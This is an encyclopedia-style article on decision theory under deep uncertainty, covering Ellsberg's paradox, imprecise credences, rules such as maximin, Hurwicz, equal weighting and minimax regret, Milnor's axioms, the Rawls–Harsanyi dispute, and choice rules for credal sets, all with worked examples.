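# Decision-making under deep uncertainty and imprecise probabilities

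## What is deep uncertainty?

Deep uncertainty exists when the probabilities, the model linking acts to outcomes, or the list of possible outcomes is unknown or disputed. Decision-making under deep uncertainty is the study, by philosophers, economists, statisticians and public planners, of how to choose when nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on what might happen. A motor insurer can look up how often drivers of a given age crash, but a government deciding how high to build a sea wall for the year 2100 has no such record. Its climate models disagree, experts disagree about the models, and something nobody has thought of may well matter more than anything the models include.

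The theory that such cases put under strain is expected utility theory. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) shows its parts. A cook making an omelette must decide whether to crack in one more egg, which may be rotten. The *states* are the ways the world might be (fresh egg, rotten egg). The *acts* are the options (crack it, leave it). Each act in each state leads to an *outcome*: a large omelette, a ruined one, or the small one the cook gets by leaving the egg alone. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the cook's lights, and a *credence* is a degree of belief in a state, between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an act adds up the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence in the state that produces it:

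EU(act) = Σ credence(state) × utility(outcome of the act in that state)

Suppose the large omelette has utility 10, the small one 6 and the ruined one 0, and the cook's credence that the egg is fresh is 0.9. Cracking the egg has expected utility 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Leaving it has expected utility 6, whatever the egg is like. So the cook should crack the egg, and the same holds for any credence above 0.6. Now suppose the cook is in a rented cottage with one undated egg at the back of the fridge. The arithmetic is just as easy, but it is not obvious where the credence should come from, or whether it is above 0.6.

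The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its best-known modern form in 1954. He proved, without assuming that people have credences, that anyone whose preferences obey a certain list of axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with one particular probability function. Two of those axioms are important for what follows. Completeness requires that, for any two acts, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The sure-thing principle requires that if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that state should make no difference to the choice between them.

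### Risk and uncertainty

Most discussions start from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. "Uncertainty" was for cases in which no such group exists, usually because the situation is too nearly unique. The distinction mattered to Knight because businesses can pool risks. A company insuring ten thousand houses faces a fairly steady yearly bill for fires, and in this sense a measurable uncertainty is, as Knight put it, "not in effect an uncertainty at all". The founder of a new kind of business has no group of similar cases to pool. Knight argued that pure profit exists because people cannot calculate such uncertainties, and that perfect competition would eliminate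 it if they could.

Knight's distinction is less radical than its reputation suggests, though. He conceded that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how people act in a single, isolated decision. He thought they express their opinion as a probability and regard it as they would any other.

John Maynard Keynes understood a probability as the degree of belief that a body of evidence justifies. He argued that many probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of them cannot even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought, the probability of rain may be neither greater than, less than, nor equal to the probability of no rain. In his view, if new evidence made a number available, that number would belong to a new probability, since the old one had no numerical value to discover.

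Keynes later applied the point to investment. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) described roulette, life expectancy and even the weather as at most moderately uncertain. He wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention. Yet he added that practical people have to act, and so behave as if they had a proper calculation of probabilities behind them. Like Knight, Keynes thought that numerical probabilities are often unavailable and that people act much as if they had them.

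### Three kinds of ignorance

Not knowing can mean several things. A cook deciding whether to use an egg that may be stale, for example, may know exactly what could happen and what would follow from it, and lack only the probabilities. Or the cook may not know the model, meaning how acts produce outcomes, such as whether one stale egg among five would spoil the dish or go unnoticed. Or something may happen that the cook never considered, such as a guest's allergic reaction to eggs.

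Economists distinguish between not knowing the probabilities and not knowing the right model. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) follows a classification by Hansen and Marinacci. An agent facing *risk* has one fully specified probability distribution. An agent facing *ambiguity* has a set of distributions and assumes that one of them is correct, but does not know which. Under *misspecification*, the agent allows that the truth may lie outside the set. The Channel Tunnel forecasts illustrate misspecification. Most of them left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by ferry companies, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still did not carry the predicted number of passengers. Averaging the forecasts would have helped little, since most of them left out the same factors.

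*Types of uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler 2013) argues that reducing all of this to ignorance of the state makes the uncertainty more severe. The cook could draw up a longer list of states ("rotten, and it ruins everything", "rotten, and nobody notices") and attach credences to those, but a cook with little evidence about the egg has even less about these combinations of egg and outcome. The longer list also cannot include an outcome that nobody has thought of, a predicament that the literature calls unawareness.

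Planners often use a slightly different definition. In RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the term covers cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the models, the probability distributions, or how to value the outcomes. The last item concerns values rather than facts, and most of the theory sets it aside by taking the utilities as given.

### Ellsberg's urn

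If Knight and Keynes were right that people act as if they had probabilities, deep uncertainty might be a fact about evidence with no consequences for choice. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young economist, devised a simple case against that. Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), asked readers to imagine an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other sixty are black or yellow, in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and there are four bets:

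| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II: on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people very frequently choose bet I over bet II and bet IV over bet III. These choices are attractive because the number of winning balls is known. Bet I wins on exactly 30 balls and bet IV on exactly 60, while bet II could win on anything from none to 60 and bet III on anything from 30 to 90.

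Suppose, though, that a person who chooses this way is maximising expected utility with credences r, b and y in red, black and yellow. There are only two prizes, so we can set the utility of $100 to 1 and of $0 to 0. The expected utility of each bet is then the credence that it wins.

- Bet I has expected utility r and bet II has b. Preferring I means that r > b.
- Bet III has expected utility r + y and bet IV has b + y. Preferring IV means that b + y > r + y.
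- Take y from both sides of the second inequality and it becomes b > r, which contradicts the first.

No values of r, b and y are consistent with these choices. This holds whether or not r is one third, and however much the agent likes money, as long as $100 is better than nothing. The choices also directly violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Bets I and II pay the same as each other if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV. The two pairs differ only in what yellow pays, and under the principle that difference should not reverse anyone's preference.

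Ellsberg argued against treating these choices as mistakes, because many people stand by them even after someone explains the contradiction. In informal questioning, the economist Paul Samuelson held to the axioms, others broke them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa broke them and felt guilty. Savage, at least when last asked, was among those who wanted to keep violating them after reflection. These are anecdotes, and experiments are needed to show how common the pattern is among ordinary subjects, but they make it hard to dismiss the choices as carelessness. Ellsberg thought that, besides payoffs and likelihoods, people respond to the *ambiguity* of their information: how much of it there is, how reliable it is, and whether it is consistent.

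A different explanation keeps precise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes Al-Najjar and Weinstein's proposal that people treat the urn like a bet offered by a stranger who may have fixed the odds. If you suspect that there will be few black balls whenever you bet on black, and few yellow ones whenever you bet on red or yellow, you will choose as Ellsberg's subjects did. This suspicion may well partly explain people's choices, but it does not settle how someone without it should choose when they do not know the proportion.

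### Sets of probabilities

The main formal response to deep uncertainty is to represent an agent's beliefs with a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. This set is called a *credal set*, though some authors call it a "representor". When the agent receives new evidence, they update every distribution in the set in the usual way. The agent's credence in an event is *imprecise* when the distributions assign different probabilities to it.

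For the urn, the set is easy to write down. Everyone on the committee agrees that red has probability 1/3. If λ is the probability of black, yellow gets whatever remains, so the credal set contains all distributions (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) with λ anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Each bet now has one expected value for each member. Its *lower expectation* is the smallest of these and its *upper expectation* is the largest:

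| Bet | Expected utility | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II: on black | λ | 0 | 2/3 |
| III: on red or yellow | 1 − λ | 1/3 | 1 |
| IV: on black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Someone who goes by the lower expectations prefers I to II (1/3 against 0) and IV to III (2/3 against 1/3), which is the common pattern. Someone who goes by the upper expectations prefers II to I and III to IV, and Ellsberg found a smaller group who chose that way. The credal set describes only a state of belief, so a decision rule is also needed to choose between the bets.

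The end points of separate intervals for black and yellow also don't show how the two colours' probabilities are related. A bet on black has a lower expectation of 0, and so does a bet on yellow, but holding both is equivalent to holding bet IV, whose lower expectation is 2/3. This is because the committee members who give black a low probability give yellow a high one.

A defence of the common pattern of choices among Ellsberg's subjects has to hold that their belief is itself indefinite. The set of probabilities could also be read as meaning that the agent has one true credence in black but doesn't know exactly what it is. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on imprecise probabilities reports, the philosopher Katie Steele pointed out that this reading doesn't help defend the subjects' choices. If they had one true distribution, a rational choice would maximise expected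 utility by it, and no single distribution fits the pattern.

Credal sets can also arise from precise opinions. Suppose you give probability 0.6 to a drought next year and 0.7 to a rise in grain prices, but have no idea how the two are related. The probability of both could then be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Credal sets can also represent disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert gives each of two events probability 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both are sure that the events are independent. If we average their opinions, each event gets probability 1/2, but both together get 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires. Averaging therefore loses the independence that both experts agreed on, while the set of their two opinions preserves it.

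### The case for imprecise credences, and the reply

One reason to give up single-number probabilities is that the choice of number is often arbitrary. Someone who puts the probability that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080 at 0.75 would struggle to explain why it isn't 0.75001 or 0.7497. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses this example to suggest that precise Bayesianism, the view that rational credences are always single numbers, ascribes far more definite opinions to people than they have or ought to have. The argument is not very strong on its own. A precise Bayesian can answer that all measurement involves some rounding, and an interval's end points are just as hard to defend to the fifth decimal place.

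A more fundamental argument comes from the weight of evidence. If you have watched a coin land a hundred times, about half of them heads, it seems right to give heads a credence of 0.5. The same credence seems right for a coin that could be biased in any way, yet you clearly know much more about the first coin. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its *weight*. More evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it increases the weight. The philosopher James Joyce argues that credences should reflect this weight. A credal set can do so by assigning heads exactly 0.5 for the first coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the second.

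A precise Bayesian can reasonably answer that the two credences differ in how they respond to new evidence. If every bias is equally likely at first, seeing one head moves the credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3 for the unfamiliar coin. For the familiar coin, after a hundred tosses split evenly, one more head moves it only to about 0.505. Precise credences can therefore represent the weight of evidence, but they cannot justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin, since a single bet on either has the same expected utility. The imprecise account also has a difficulty, because the width of an interval is a poor measure of weight. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other about the bias may leave you with a wide interval despite plenty of evidence.

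The more general reply behind these is that you can always form a best guess. Frank Ramsey, the philosopher who pioneered the betting account of belief in the 1920s, held that a person's degree of belief is roughly how far they are prepared to act on that belief. Since everyone has to act, everyone has degrees of belief. A reader commenting on the forum post *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* argues that if you cannot do better than assigning 1/n to each of n outcomes, you have a perfectly legitimate distribution and can calculate with it.

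But 1/n depends on how you count the possibilities. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste. If you divide the possibilities for the next object into toothpaste and not toothpaste, the probability of toothpaste is 1/2. If you count toothpaste, jellyfish and anything else, it is 1/3. Continuous quantities have the same problem. Say an ice crystal takes between one and two hours to fall through a cloud. If you spread your credence evenly over the time, the chance that it takes less than 80 minutes is 1/3. If you spread it evenly over the speed, which describes the same ignorance, the chance is 1/2. A precise Bayesian can reply that choosing a way of counting is itself a judgement, and that people do bring background knowledge to it. That seems right for coins and urns, but it is much less reassuring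 when people lack that background knowledge.

Ellsberg granted, for the sake of argument, that people can weigh all their evidence, including rumour and intuition, and arrive at a final estimate of the likelihoods. They can still ask how much that estimate is worth. Defenders of imprecise credences think the answer can properly affect which of two bets a person takes, whereas precise Bayesians think it should not, because the estimate already reflects everything that bears on the likelihoods. In a passage that Ellsberg quotes, Savage also admitted to feeling "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others, and complained that neither the theory of personal probability nor any other device had made the notion of being sure or unsure less vague.

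## How can one choose with no probabilities at all?

In the most extreme cases of deep uncertainty, an agent knows what every act would yield in every state but has no grounds for giving the states any particular probabilities. Say a settler must plant one of four crops on land with no weather records. The year may turn out dry, mild or wet, and the harvests have these utilities:

| Crop | Dry | Mild | Wet |
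|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| D | 2 | 8 | 8 |

Crop A is best in a dry year, B in a mild one and C in a wet one. No crop matches or beats another in all three, so the settler needs another principle to rule any of them out.

### Five rules

The most cautious rule is *maximin*, put forward by the statistician Abraham Wald in 1950, which is to choose the act whose worst outcome is best. The worst harvests are 5, 2, 0 and 2, so the settler plants A. The opposite rule, *maximax*, is to choose the act whose best outcome is best. Under this rule the settler plants C, whose best harvest is 16.

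The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, Hurwicz had in mind cases where the evidence is too sparse for any probabilities. The agent picks a number α between 0 and 1, a degree of optimism, and gives each act the score

α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome

A scores 5 whatever α is, B scores 2 + 12α, C scores 16α and D scores 2 + 6α. A has the highest score when α is below 0.25, B when it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and C when it is above 0.5. Setting α to 0 gives maximin, and setting it to 1 gives maximax.

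*Equal weighting* goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century. The agent gives every state the same probability and maximises expected utility. The averages are 5 for A, about 6.3 for B, about 5.3 for C and 6 for D, so the settler plants B.

The last rule, *minimax regret*, comes from Savage. Regret is the gap between what an act yields in a state and the best that was available in that state. Gulko and Leung (2015), in *Maximin Safety*, write the regret of an act as the largest such gap:

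regret(act) = max over states of (best available utility in the state − utility of the act in the state)

The best available harvests are 5 in a dry year, 14 in a mild one and 16 in a wet one, which gives these gaps:

| Crop | Dry | Mild | Wet | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

D has the smallest maximum regret. So each of the four crops is best under at least one rule, and the settler has to decide which rule to use.

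### What goes wrong with each

Maximin compares acts only by their worst outcomes, so the settler would still plant A if B yielded 14,000 in a mild year instead of 14. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) gives the example of a firm that may face a recession or a boom. If every possible profit in a recession is lower than every possible profit in a boom, a firm that follows maximin will plan only for the recession. Maximax has the reverse fault, since the settler would still plant C if it yielded −1,000 in dry and mild years.

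Hurwicz's rule considers only an option's best and worst outcomes. Suppose a pest cuts crop D's harvest in a mild year from 8 to 2. D's best outcome is still 8 and its worst is still 2, so its score doesn't change, whatever the value of α, even though the crop is now clearly worse.

As with the stranger's bag of toothpaste and jellyfish, the result of equal weighting depends on how the agent divides up the states. If the settler splits "dry" into "dry in spring", "dry in summer" and "dry all year", each with the same harvests as "dry", there are five states with probability 1/5 each. A still averages 5, but B falls to 4.6, D to 4.4 and C to 3.2. The settler switches from B to A without learning anything about the weather.

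The option that minimax regret selects can depend on which other options are available. Suppose the seed merchant has run out of C, which the settler wasn't going to plant. The best available harvest in a wet year is now 8 instead of 16, so the largest regret drops from 13 to 5 for B, from 8 to 6 for D, and from 11 to 9 for A. B's is now the smallest, so the settler switches from D to B.

This dependence has limits, because adding an option that is worse than some other option in every state never changes anyone's regrets, as Gulko and Leung point out. People's actual choices are less stable. In an experiment they describe, 36% of 106 people preferred a Cross pen to $6 in cash. When the experimenters also offered another group an unattractive second pen, 46% took the Cross pen and 2% took the ugly one. Menu dependence isn't reasonable just because many people show it, but Stoye (2011), in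 *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, is more sympathetic to it and treats it as the behavioural sign that someone perceives ambiguity.

### Milnor's axioms

The mathematician John Milnor looked for a more systematic way to compare the rules. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND memorandum that appeared in print in 1954, set out conditions that a good rule might satisfy and worked out which rules satisfy them. All the rules above pass several of them. They rank every pair of acts consistently, they do not depend on the labels of acts or states (*symmetry*), and they prefer an act that is better in every state (*domination*). They disagree about four others:

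- *Row adjunction*: adding a new act does not change how the old ones rank against each other.
- *Column linearity*: adding the same bonus to every act in one state changes nothing.
- *Column duplication*: splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing.
- *Convexity*: if two acts are equally good, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either.

| Rule | Row adjunction | Column linearity | Column duplication | Convexity |
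|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hurwicz (α above 0) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The settler's table shows most of these failures. Maximin violates column linearity. Suppose the government promises a drought payment worth 5 whatever the settler plants. The worst outcomes are now 5 for A, 3 for B, 0 for C and 7 for D, so maximin switches from A to D, even though the payment doesn't change how much better one crop does than another. Hurwicz's rule violates convexity. Take C and a mirror-image crop that yields (0, 16, 0). A coin toss between them has expected yields of (0, 8, 8), which Hurwicz's rule scores at 8α, half the score of either crop alone.

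No rule can satisfy every condition in the table. Maskin's *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) restates Milnor's theorem that only equal weighting gives a consistent ranking and satisfies symmetry, domination, row adjunction and column linearity. This is because symmetry makes a unit of utility in a dry year count as much as a unit in a mild one, and column linearity keeps them equal whatever else the acts yield, so only the total can matter. But equal weighting fails column duplication, which Maskin thinks captures complete ignorance better than any other condition.

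Column duplication is also a stronger condition than it looks. Compare C, which yields (0, 0, 16), with a crop that yields (16, 16, 0). Neither distinguishes dry years from mild ones, so we can merge those two states. The crops then yield (0, 16) and (16, 0), and by symmetry they are equally good. Symmetry also lets us rearrange (16, 16, 0) as (0, 16, 16), so C must rank equally with a crop that yields 16 in both mild and wet years. This argument is the core of a theorem by Hurwicz, which states that if the ranking does not depend on the menu or on how we divide the states, only the best and worst outcomes can count. If we also require convexity, the best outcome no longer counts, which leaves maximin.

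That result is hard to accept, because (0, 16, 16) is better than C in one state and worse in none. In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) uses this conflict to prove that no rule can be transitive, symmetric between states, and independent of both the menu and how the states are divided, while also ranking one act above another whenever it is better in some state and worse in none. The economist Ken Binmore had treated dependence on the division of states as a fatal flaw in equal weighting. Gustafsson replies that every plausible rule has this problem, so it cannot be a reason to prefer a rival to equal weighting.

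There are several ways to avoid this problem, but each has a drawback. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that several of the five conditions are contested. For example, some hold that polite people may let the other available options affect their choice, as a guest might take a small slice of cake only when a larger one is left for someone else. Congar and Maniquet's *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance* requires transitivity only for strict preference. Exactly three rules satisfy this and the paper's other conditions: a cautious refinement of maximin, its bold counterpart and a neutral combination of the two. Gustafsson considers counting two states as different only if some possible option has different outcomes in them, but admits that this would probably increase the number of states enormously.

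Even the axiomatic case for maximin needs an extra assumption. Puppe and Schlag show that Milnor's axioms identify maximin uniquely only if the possible payoffs in different states overlap. When every boom profit exceeds every recession profit, the firm could satisfy the same axioms by ignoring the recession and applying maximin to the boom.

### Rawls and Harsanyi

The best-known dispute over these rules is about justice. The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would agree to behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own class, talents or aims in life. He argued that they would reason by maximin and judge each society by the position of its worst-off members. This leads to the *difference principle*, which says that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. The economist John Harsanyi had used much the same thought experiment in the 1950s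 with a different rule. Each person assumes an equal chance of being any member of society and maximises expected utility. That expected utility equals the average utility of the members, so they choose the society with the highest average.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacked maximin with an everyday example. You live in New York and can take either a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but to take the Chicago job you must catch a plane, which might crash. Maximin requires you to stay in New York however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi argued that people who follow the rule act as if the worst case had a probability of one or nearly one, whether or not they think in terms of probabilities, and that nothing justifies such a high probability.

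Rawls had already conceded that maximin is not a good rule in general. In a choice between (0, n) and (1/n, 1), maximin always favours the second, and Rawls agreed that this is irrational when n is large enough. He defended the rule only where three conditions hold: people have no sound basis for probabilities, they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the alternatives could have intolerable outcomes. Harsanyi's example of the flight to Chicago does not count against this restricted claim, because airlines have accident records and so the first condition is not met.

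Harsanyi's better argument is that maximin gives sensible advice only where expected utility would give much the same advice. Suppose the guaranteed minimum has utility 10, the best possible outcome has utility 11, and an intolerable life has utility 0. Someone maximising expected utility will refuse to gamble on the 11 if the chance of the intolerable life is more than one in eleven. That threshold is low mainly because of Rawls's second and third conditions, which are reflected in the utilities. Rawls could reply that people behind the veil do not know their own aims and so cannot fill in these utilities, and that they cannot tell whether the chance is above or below one in eleven.

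On Harsanyi's model they know the chance of an intolerable life, because it equals the share of people who live one. If 5% of a society have a utility of 0 and the rest have 11, the average is 10.45, so Harsanyi's rule ranks this society above one where everybody has 10. Many people would find that unacceptable. But the difference principle has unwelcome results too. Harsanyi imagines two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient should get the drug, as the worse off of the two.

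Harsanyi also argued, much as Ramsey had, that a rational person cannot avoid using subjective probabilities. If one bet pays $100 when a candidate wins, another pays $100 when the candidate loses, and you choose the first, you have implicitly put the chance of a win at one half or more. But this assumes that you choose by expected utility, and most of Ellsberg's subjects did not.

The more persuasive defence of 1/n is moral. Harsanyi suggests reading it as a commitment to give everyone's interests the same weight. This reading avoids the usual objection to equal weighting, because people are a much less arbitrary unit than kinds of weather. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, likewise holds that the two men disagreed about moral ideals and that neither made a technical mistake. Rawls's model expresses autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's expresses impersonality. Rawls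 (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice "two very different things" and defended the first without relying on the second. Harsanyi seems right that maximin is a poor general rule for choice, but that leaves open whether a society should give priority to its worst-off members.

The veil of ignorance also restricts which principles either side can defend. De Coninck and Van De Putte (2024), in *Original position arguments*, prove that, roughly, the veil can support a principle only if the principle's recommendations do not depend on who gets what or in which circumstances. Suppose one of two people will do well and the other badly. A planner might think it fairer to let chance decide who does well than to fix it in advance, but the two policies look the same from behind the veil.

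### When to use which

Equal weighting is reasonable when there is a natural way to divide the states, as with the faces of an untested die or the members of a society. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides for engineers, recommends it to people who can list all the possibilities and are unlikely to be surprised. Maximin suits contests against an opponent who will pick the worst state for you, and decisions where some outcomes are intolerable and a safe option is good enough. The slides suggest maximin for people in charge of health and safety, but it is a bad guide for them if every option carries a remote possibility of death, as in Harsanyi's example.

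Minimax regret suits people who will later have to defend their decision against the alternatives, such as elected politicians, provided that something outside their control fixes the list of options. Otherwise, whoever writes the list can influence the choice by adding or removing options. Hurwicz's rule suits cases where only the range of possible outcomes is known. No evidence could tell the settler what α should be, so it is more useful to ask how optimistic the settler would have to be to prefer B to A (α above 0.25) or C to B (α above 0.5). Maximax is hard to defend unless the worst outcomes of all the options are about equally bearable, as when an investor can lose only a small stake.

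Complete ignorance is rare, however, and these rules can ignore what little people know. If the settler learned from a neighbour that at most one year in five is dry, maximin would still choose A because it yields more in a dry year. But D's expected utility would then be at least 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8, compared with 5 for A. Gamma-maximin, which chooses the act with the highest lower expectation, would therefore choose D.

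## How can one choose with a set of probabilities?

Most people who face deep uncertainty know more than the settler did at first, but less than expected utility theory requires. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, give the example of John, a 70-year-old smoker who wants to know his chance of developing heart disease within ten years. In May 2010, five online calculators put it at 25%, 25%, 27%, 50% and 53%. Researchers must choose the variables, data and statistical technique behind each calculator, and John has no good grounds for trusting one over another. We can represent his belief by a credal set in which the probability ranges from 0.25 to 0.53. Extra insurance may then be worth buying if the probability is 0.53 but not if it is 0.25.

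### Rules for a credal set

Several rules extend expected utility to such a set. Write EU_P(a) for the expected utility of act a on distribution P, and lower(a) and upper(a) for its lower and upper expectations. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares five rules:

- *Gamma-maximin*: choose the act with the highest lower(a).
- *Gamma-maximax*: choose the act with the highest upper(a).
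- *Interval dominance*: reject a if some available act b has lower(b) > upper(a).
- *Maximality*: reject a if some available act b has EU_P(b) > EU_P(a) for every P in the set.
- *E-admissibility*: permit a only if some P in the set has EU_P(a) ≥ EU_P(b) for every available act b.

The credal set is often written as "Gamma". Maximality owes much to the economist Amartya Sen's work on choice with incomplete rankings, and the statistician Peter Walley is the main advocate of using it with imprecise probabilities. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced E-admissibility in 1974.

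Suppose that an event E has a probability p between 0.3 and 0.7, and that four acts are available:

| Act | If E | If not E | Expected utility | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 | 10p | 3 | 7 |
| g | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) | 3 | 7 |
| h | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| m | 9 | −1 | 10p − 1 | 2 | 6 |

Under Gamma-maximin the agent picks h, and under Gamma-maximax either f or g. Gamma-maximin is milder than plain maximin because it uses the worst distribution rather than the worst state. Suppose the agent's best guess for p is 0.5, but they trust that guess only 60%. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed in 1952 that such a person should score each act by 0.6 times its expected utility on the best guess plus 0.4 times its worst outcome. For f that gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3, which is also its lower expectation in the table. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) explain in *Quantifying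 Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* that the score always equals the lower expectation over the set that mixes the best guess with every possible distribution in those proportions. Here that set is the range from 0.3 to 0.7.

Interval dominance keeps all four acts, since the highest lower expectation is 4 and no act has an upper expectation below that. It keeps even m, which pays one less than f whether or not E happens, because it compares m's expected utility at p = 0.7 with f's at p = 0.3, though p cannot have both values at once. Troffaes first removes any act that does worse than another in some state and better in none. This would remove m, but interval dominance can still keep an act that is worse than another at every probability in the range. In his example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 4 on heads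 and nothing on tails, while another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. The second is better only if the probability of heads is above 0.75, which is outside the range, yet interval dominance permits it.

Maximality compares acts in pairs, using the same distribution for both. It rules out m, because f beats m by exactly 1 on every distribution. It keeps h, because h beats f when p is below 0.4 and beats g when p is above 0.6. But h is not E-admissible, because no single distribution makes it at least as good as both f and g. At p = 0.5, for instance, f and g are each worth 5, which is more than h. So maximality allows f, g and h, while E-admissibility allows only f and g.

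### Tossing a coin

The case for h becomes weaker if the agent can toss a fair coin and take f on heads and g on tails. The expected utility of doing so is

½ × 10p + ½ × 10(1 − p) = 5

The p cancels out, so the coin toss is worth 5 under every distribution, while h is worth 4. Once the coin toss is available, maximality rejects h too, and Gamma-maximin selects the coin toss.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove a similar general result in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. If a credal set is convex and includes its boundary, and no distribution in the set makes a given act best, then some mixture of the E-admissible acts has higher expected utility than that act under every distribution in the set. So when the agent can choose any mixture, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same acts, a result that goes back to Walley.

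The settler's crops are another example. After the neighbour's report that at most one year in five is dry, Gamma-maximin selected crop D. But on every distribution that fits the report, either B or C has a higher expected yield than D, so D is not E-admissible. By the theorem, some mixture of B and C must then have a higher expected yield than D on all of these distributions. If utility is proportional to area, the settler can get such a mixture by dividing the land instead of randomizing. Planting 59% of it with B and 41% with C gives 1.18 in a dry year, 8.26 in a mild one and 8.33 in a wet one, while D gives 2, 8 and 8. The mixed field does worse than D only in dry years, which are too rare to outweigh its advantage in the others.

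Maximality misses this because it compares acts only two at a time. Neither f nor g rules out h on its own, and only a comparison of all three shows that h is never best. Adding mixtures to the menu usually fixes this, but Schervish and colleagues found an exception. Three acts pay (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (1, 0, 0) and (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2) across three states. On the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), all three have an expected utility of 0.2. The credal set contains distributions arbitrarily close to this one but does not include it. On every distribution in the set, one of the first two acts beats the third, so the third is not E-admissible. But no single mixture of the first two beats the third on all of these distributions, so maximality permits it.

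If we add the missing distribution to the set, the third act becomes E-admissible, while the maximal acts stay the same. We can therefore tell from a three-way choice whether the agent's belief includes that distribution, but not from pairwise preferences, even with mixtures available. This matters more for the theory of what choices reveal about beliefs than for practice, since it is hard to imagine evidence that would show whether a single boundary point belongs in the set.

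The coin toss less clearly counts against h when it is not an available option. The philosopher Seamus Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, finds it odd to reject an option because it would lose to one that is unavailable. A private person can nearly always toss a coin, but a government may be unable to let chance decide whether to build a dam. If the coin toss is available, maximality also rejects h, and if it is not, the argument against h no longer applies. Either way, the coin toss gives little reason to prefer E-admissibility to maximality.

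A supporter of E-admissibility can still object that h would be the wrong choice whatever the right probability is. But ordinary expected utility theory also permits acts that are the wrong choice in every state. For example, someone certain that p is 0.5 should prefer a sure 6 to both f and g, although f is better if E happens and g is better if it does not. A defender of maximality can ask why distributions should be treated differently from states.

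The order of events matters too. *Randomize at your own Risk*, a paper on experiments that pay subjects for one randomly chosen decision, points out that a coin toss hedges completely against an unknown probability only if the uncertainty is resolved before the toss. If the coin is tossed first, the agent then has either f or g, and neither is better than h under every distribution. An agent who follows Gamma-maximin would then want to swap that option for h.

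### Unanimity and inertia

Maximality starts from the idea that an agent prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. The economist Truman Bewley proposed this account of preference in 1986 as a theory of choice under Knight's uncertainty. He kept most of the standard axioms but dropped completeness, so the agent may lack a preference between two acts without being indifferent between them.

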